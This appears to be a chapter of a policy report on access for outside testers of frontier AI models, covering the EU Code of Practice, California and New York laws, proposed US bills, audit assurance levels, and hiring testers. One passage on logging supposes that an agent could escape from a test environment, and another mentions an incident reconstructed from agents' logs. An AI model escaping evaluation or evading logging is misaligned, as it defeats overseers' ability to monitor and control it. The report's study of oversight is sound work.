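The most detailed access rules are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that EU regulators will presume that a company following the code complies with the AI Act. Companies that don't sign have to prove compliance another way, with more paperwork and less legal certainty.

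Appendix 3.4 sets out what testing teams need, and Appendix 3.5 extends those provisions to outsiders and adds conditions.

| | Developer's own testers | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | A team that combines technical expertise with knowledge of the risk, shown for example by a PhD, a widely used test or three years' relevant work | "Significant domain expertise", plus skill and experience in testing models |
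| Access | "Adequate access to the model", including, as appropriate, activations, gradients, chains of thought and a helpful-only version | The same, subject to rules on background checks |
| Information | Model specifications, relevant training data, test sets and past results, as appropriate | The same |
| Time | Enough to design, debug, run and analyse the tests; "at least 20 business days" for most | The same |
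| Compute and support | Budgets for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, plus engineering help | The same, though the developer may take the testers' word that they have enough staff |
| Other conditions | None specific to testing | Independence, secure systems and an agreement to protect commercial secrets |

This is close to equal treatment on paper, but the developer makes the first judgement about what is "adequate", and two teams can both have adequate access even when one has far more than the other.

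The code sets a higher bar for outsiders' skill. A firm of biologists that had never tested a model wouldn't qualify, however much they knew about viruses, but a developer could put the same biologists on a team with its own experienced testers. The rule is sensible because a bad outside test could give false comfort, but it also makes it harder for newcomers to get the experience they need to qualify.

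The information list covers some of the facts about training that matter most. From "relevant training data", a tester should be able to learn whether the model had seen the test questions, and get at least a hint of what the developer filtered out. The list doesn't mention which tasks earned rewards, whether the developer penalised the model's written reasoning, or a series of checkpoints from one training run. The European Commission defines "including" as introducing a minimum, so testers can argue for more, but they would have to know what to ask for.

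Twenty business days would help a lot with compute. At the rate limit of 2 million tokens a minute used in the earlier examples, a model running day and night for four weeks can use about 80 billion tokens. Four testers sharing that limit would get 20 billion each, enough for the 15-billion-token software test that a tester with three days could only sample.

A developer can skip outside testing in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the whole process. The new model must score no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, except by a negligible margin or through minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also not foresee any materially different danger, or know of any difference between the models that would materially raise the risk.

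This exemption depends on the skill of the developer's own testers. If they use a harness that discards the model's notes, the new model may appear no stronger than the old one, and the developer could skip the outside test that might have exposed the mistake. The code requires good elicitation in these benchmark tests, but initially only the developer checks whether it was good.

The second exemption applies when a developer searches early and still can't find a qualified outsider. The code suggests a public call open for 20 business days. A developer that used such a call and then gave the testers 20 days would need to start at least eight weeks before release. If the search fails, the developer can go ahead without outside testers, but it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A shortage of skilled testers can therefore cancel the right of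 access.

Before the code was final, the think tank interface proposed making this search the only exemption. It argued that a firm requirement would give new testing organisations the certainty they need to enter the market. This is plausible, because nobody will train testers for work that developers can decline to buy. But the requirement would take effect years before most of the new testers were competent.

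### What California and New York require

Neither state gives outside testers a right of access. California's *SB 53* requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage severe risks. Their reports on new models must also state "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Another firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), adds the words "if any", so a developer that used no outside testers can comply by saying so.

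As first introduced, New York's RAISE Act would have required large developers to hire outside auditors to verify compliance. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final version dropped this requirement and that California's law also lacks it, although California's own expert group had recommended third-party audits.

New York's governor signed amendments in March 2026 that bring the state's law into line with California's. They take effect on 1 January 2027, and the state's Department of Financial Services will write the rules and enforce them (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). As in California, developers must report how far outside testers were involved. They can remove trade secrets from the published report if they justify the removal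 and keep records, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that SB 53 leaves developers, "which hold much of the relevant technical expertise", to design their own safety practices, and relies on government bodies to verify their claims. The report adds that California will need to strengthen the organisations that do the evaluating. SB 53 makes developers publish more for skilled readers to analyse, but it doesn't let those readers run their own tests. The disclosure rule would be more useful if it also covered which versions outsiders tested, for how many days, and with what token budget, which a developer could add in a few lines.

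### Proposals in Washington

No federal law requires outside testing of frontier models. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord set no deadlines at first. In December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

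None of the deadlines covers what the auditors get to see. The deadlines also mean that six rich companies will be looking for auditors in the same four weeks, when there are few to hire. A company could meet its deadline by hiring a firm that knows how to check paperwork but has never tested a model.

A coalition that includes Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) had objected to this kind of arrangement in a letter to the Senate. It wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" and asked for mandatory, independent audits.

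*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would go further. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in who would do the testing.

| Proposal | Who would test or audit | Government's role |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord (voluntary) | An auditor hired by the company | Agreed the deadlines with the companies |
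| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Regulator, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Must approve a model before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Tests models and sets safety standards |

The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill divided the outside work in two. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, licensed verification organisations would judge whether a very large developer's safety framework was adequate, and a separate auditor would certify that the company was following it. Both jobs consist largely of analysing evidence. Someone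 would still have to ensure that the underlying tests had revealed what the model could do.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensing private verifiers because the necessary tests don't exist yet. It says METR, Apollo Research and Transluce survive on "whatever access they can negotiate", and predicts that a licensed industry would attract investment and talent. Licensing could well add skilled testers faster than a single government office would, but it also raises the question of who would pay the verifiers.

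A draft bill that Anthropic has shown to Congress would let developers pay their evaluators, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results, according to Politico reporting summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent danger.

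A fixed fee removes the most direct incentive, but a firm that earns most of its income from one developer will still want the next contract. The EU code is stricter. It defines an independent tester as one with "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. Read literally, that definition might exclude a tester who couldn't work without the developer's free tokens.

### Equal access or adequate access

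Under access parity, outside testers get the same kinds of access as the developer's own testers. Apollo Research supports a strong form, in which evaluators work inside the developer and see what an employee sees. The EU code sets a weaker standard of adequate access.

Parity keeps up with the technology, while a fixed list of inputs would be out of date within a year or so. If a developer builds a tool that turns activations into text and gives it to its own testers, outside testers become entitled to it too, even if no legislator knows that such tools exist.

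But parity does little for outsiders if the insiders have very little themselves. A developer that gives its own testers five days would owe outsiders only five. After the Hugging Face incident, neither OpenAI's researchers nor METR's team had access to the main model involved, so their access was equal. A developer could also comply without sharing its best tools by moving them to a team that doesn't officially do testing. A good rule would combine parity with a minimum, such as the code's 20 business days, and would compare outsiders with anybody at the company who studies the model's behaviour.

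In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose giving auditors deep access to a developer's models, training processes, use of compute, governance records and staff, in proportion to the confidence the audit is meant to provide. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Miles Brundage works at AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent AI audits, and his co-authors include people from Apollo Research and METR, which would probably do some of these audits.

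| Level | What the auditors do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on what the company provides, and mainly assess a particular system | The best existing practice, recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and assess the company more broadly | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
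| AAL-4 | Rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Charnock and colleagues' access levels describe what a tester can do with a model, whereas the assurance levels describe how far a reader can trust the tester's conclusion. A tester with full white-box access who has to take the developer's word about training might still reach only a low assurance level. METR's study of four companies' internal agents, published after the assurance levels, seems closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1 because it covered how the companies used and monitored the agents as well as what the models could do.

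A lack of skill limits audits at the upper levels as much as a lack of access does. To rule out deception, an auditor would have to know what a doctored training record looks like. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend research and trial audits for AAL-3 and AAL-4 before these audits become compulsory. They also want an accreditation system and an official body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees company auditors in the United States.

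They also warn that an audit can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. They want each finding to list its assumptions and to lapse when one of them stops being true. Auditors would need some way to learn that the model had changed, so a login that expires on release day wouldn't be enough.

### Weights, secrets and private tests

Developers' most serious objection is that wider access makes it easier to steal a model. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model without safeguards, and the developer couldn't recall it. But testers rarely need their own copy of the weights. They can question a helpful-only version, read and edit its reasoning, and use some tools that examine its internals, all through an interface the developer controls.

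The interface has to limit what it reveals. Charnock and colleagues point out that testers can use the probabilities a model assigns to words to work out details of its size and design. They recommend accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each tester's task requires, and records of who connected and what they did. For the most sensitive material, they suggest reading rooms on the developer's premises. The EU code also calls for background checks on staff and contractors who could reach unreleased weights.

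Trade secrets are harder to protect, because people can't forget what they have read. A tester who works for Anthropic in March and Google in June may unintentionally carry useful ideas from one to the other, though the same experience makes her better at both jobs. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some material only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse records that are too sensitive to share.

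An AI summary is a reasonable compromise, but it is less informative than the original records in Blackwell's sense, and it may omit a crucial line. If the developer also chooses the summarising model and writes its instructions, the auditor must again trust the developer. She should at least be able to pick a random sample of the original records and compare it with the summary.

Wider access also takes up the developer's staff time. Charnock and colleagues propose a single contact person and standard terms, so that the two sides don't negotiate everything afresh. They also say that outsiders with more time and context miss fewer dangers and raise fewer false alarms. A false alarm could delay a release, so having fewer of them would partly make up for the staff time.

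Testers also need to keep their questions secret from developers. A developer that stores the questions could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, which would make the test worthless. The EU code forbids developers from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of outside tests "without express permission from the evaluators".

This protection conflicts with security. A developer that can't see what testers do with a helpful-only model can't tell whether one of them is planning a real attack, or whether an agent has escaped from the test. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR's team could reconstruct events only because OpenAI had kept records of what the agents did. A third party could hold encrypted logs and open them only after an incident. The developer would still see who was connected and how many tokens they were using, which might be enough to notice something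 odd.

Selective disclosure is a problem even when every individual test is good. Suppose a developer commissions five outside tests of a dangerous model, and each has a 30% chance of missing the danger, independently of the others. The chance that at least one misses it is

1 − (1 − 0.3)⁵ ≈ 0.83

If five tests each had an independent 30% chance of producing a reassuring report, a developer that could choose which report to publish would have a reassuring one 83% of the time. If it had to publish all five, they would all be reassuring only about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). Real tests tend to share blind spots, so the first figure is too high and the second too low, but the difference would still be large.

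More access would not fix this. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement that stop companies from seeking out a friendly auditor. A rule could also require testers to register each test before it starts, so that readers would know if a report was never published. Companies should still be able to correct factual errors before publication, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, but not to influence the conclusions.

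### Hiring people who can test

AISI's budget gives some idea of what a government can buy. It is £66 million a year, or at most £660,000 for each of its 100 or more technical staff. A good part of the budget must go on other staff, outside research and running tests.

Pay also affects how long people stay, which changes how much skill a given number of posts provides. In a steady state,

hires needed each year = number of posts / average stay in years

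share of staff still learning = time needed to learn / average stay

Suppose a government wants ten testers at each of the six companies in the White House accord, and a new tester needs six months to become fully useful. These invented figures illustrate how much turnover matters.

| Average stay | Hires per year | Still learning | Fully useful testers, out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 60 | 50% | 30 |
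| 2 years | 30 | 25% | 45 |
| 4 years | 15 | 12.5% | 52.5 |

To get 52.5 fully useful testers, the government would need 70 posts if testers stayed two years on average, but only 60 if they stayed four. A pay rise that doubled the average stay would therefore be worth it if it cost less than ten extra salaries, or about 17% for each of the 60 testers. Including the cost of recruiting would justify a larger rise, so capping pay may save very little if the government then has to replace half its testers every year.

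People in this field change employers. Of the 17 people in the writing and advisory groups of *Trust but Verify*, one had joined Anthropic, one OpenAI, and one California's Office of Emergency Services by the time it came out. They are mostly policy specialists, but the same employers compete for testers.

A recruit from a developer can't bring everything she knows. In Britain and the United States, people are generally free to use their general skill in a new job, but not their former employer's trade secrets. The law separates skill from information in roughly the same way as this comparison of testers. She can use her sense of when a score looks wrong, but she may not be able to tell her new colleagues that one of OpenAI's tools raises false alarms, even if that would save them a month.

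There are exceptions for reporting serious dangers. Under the EU code, for example, one sign of a healthy company is that it doesn't retaliate against people who give the authorities information about severe risks that they have good reason to believe is true. But reporting a danger is different from routinely briefing a new employer. A government that wants the information should require the developer to provide it, rather than rely on hiring someone who remembers it.

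Hiring from developers can also make testers less independent. A former employee may still own shares in the company, have friends there, or hope to go back. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, and cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and audit work.

A one-year cooling-off period before a recruit joins an institute would make much of her knowledge out of date, but would do little harm to her skill. This would matter little to an institute that already has access to training records and only needs her judgement, but it would remove much of the reason for an institute without access to hire her. A cooling-off period after she leaves the institute is more of a problem for recruitment, because good candidates may refuse a job that bars them from the best-paid work afterwards.

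### Government evaluators inside companies

The draft SAFE AI Act combines access with staffing. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would embed government evaluators in AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Celeste Maloy, one of the sponsors, says the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check the companies' work, in a statement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

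Evaluators who work beside a developer's staff can watch training as it happens, ask why a dataset was used, and learn which tools are unreliable. Their knowledge would also stay current, unlike that of people who have left a developer. METR's three weeks inside Anthropic and six days at OpenAI suggest that even short visits can reveal a good deal. A permanent team could study checkpoints before the developer chooses a final version, and it wouldn't have to negotiate each new disclosure.

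The main danger is that evaluators working inside a company would come to see its problems the way its staff do. They would get to know people whose release they might delay, and some would want to work there. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would help, but developers would worry about trade secrets, and some of what the evaluators had learned would be wasted. A mixed system might work better, with some evaluators staying at one company and others visiting several to compare them.

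The government would also have to find evaluators. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, is the obvious place for them to work, and the draft would give it powers over how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. An earlier draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have written CAISI into law and funded it, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the July version of that act, criticizes it for neglecting this side of the problem.

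Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem is time, because most of its measures would not start for 18 months. At the recent rate of about 12.5 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models would improve by almost 19 points in that time, nearly twice the gap between the best public model and the one used in a typical academic paper.

But if an institute had money from the start, it could use the 18 months to recruit testers and have them practise on old training runs that developers would lose little by sharing, as Apollo Research has proposed. By the time the full access rules took effect, those testers would have had a year or more to learn what they can find out from a training record. Congress could also make the simplest duties take effect sooner, since a developer doesn't need 18 months to answer a list of questions about training or to switch on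 a helpful-only version for a trusted tester.
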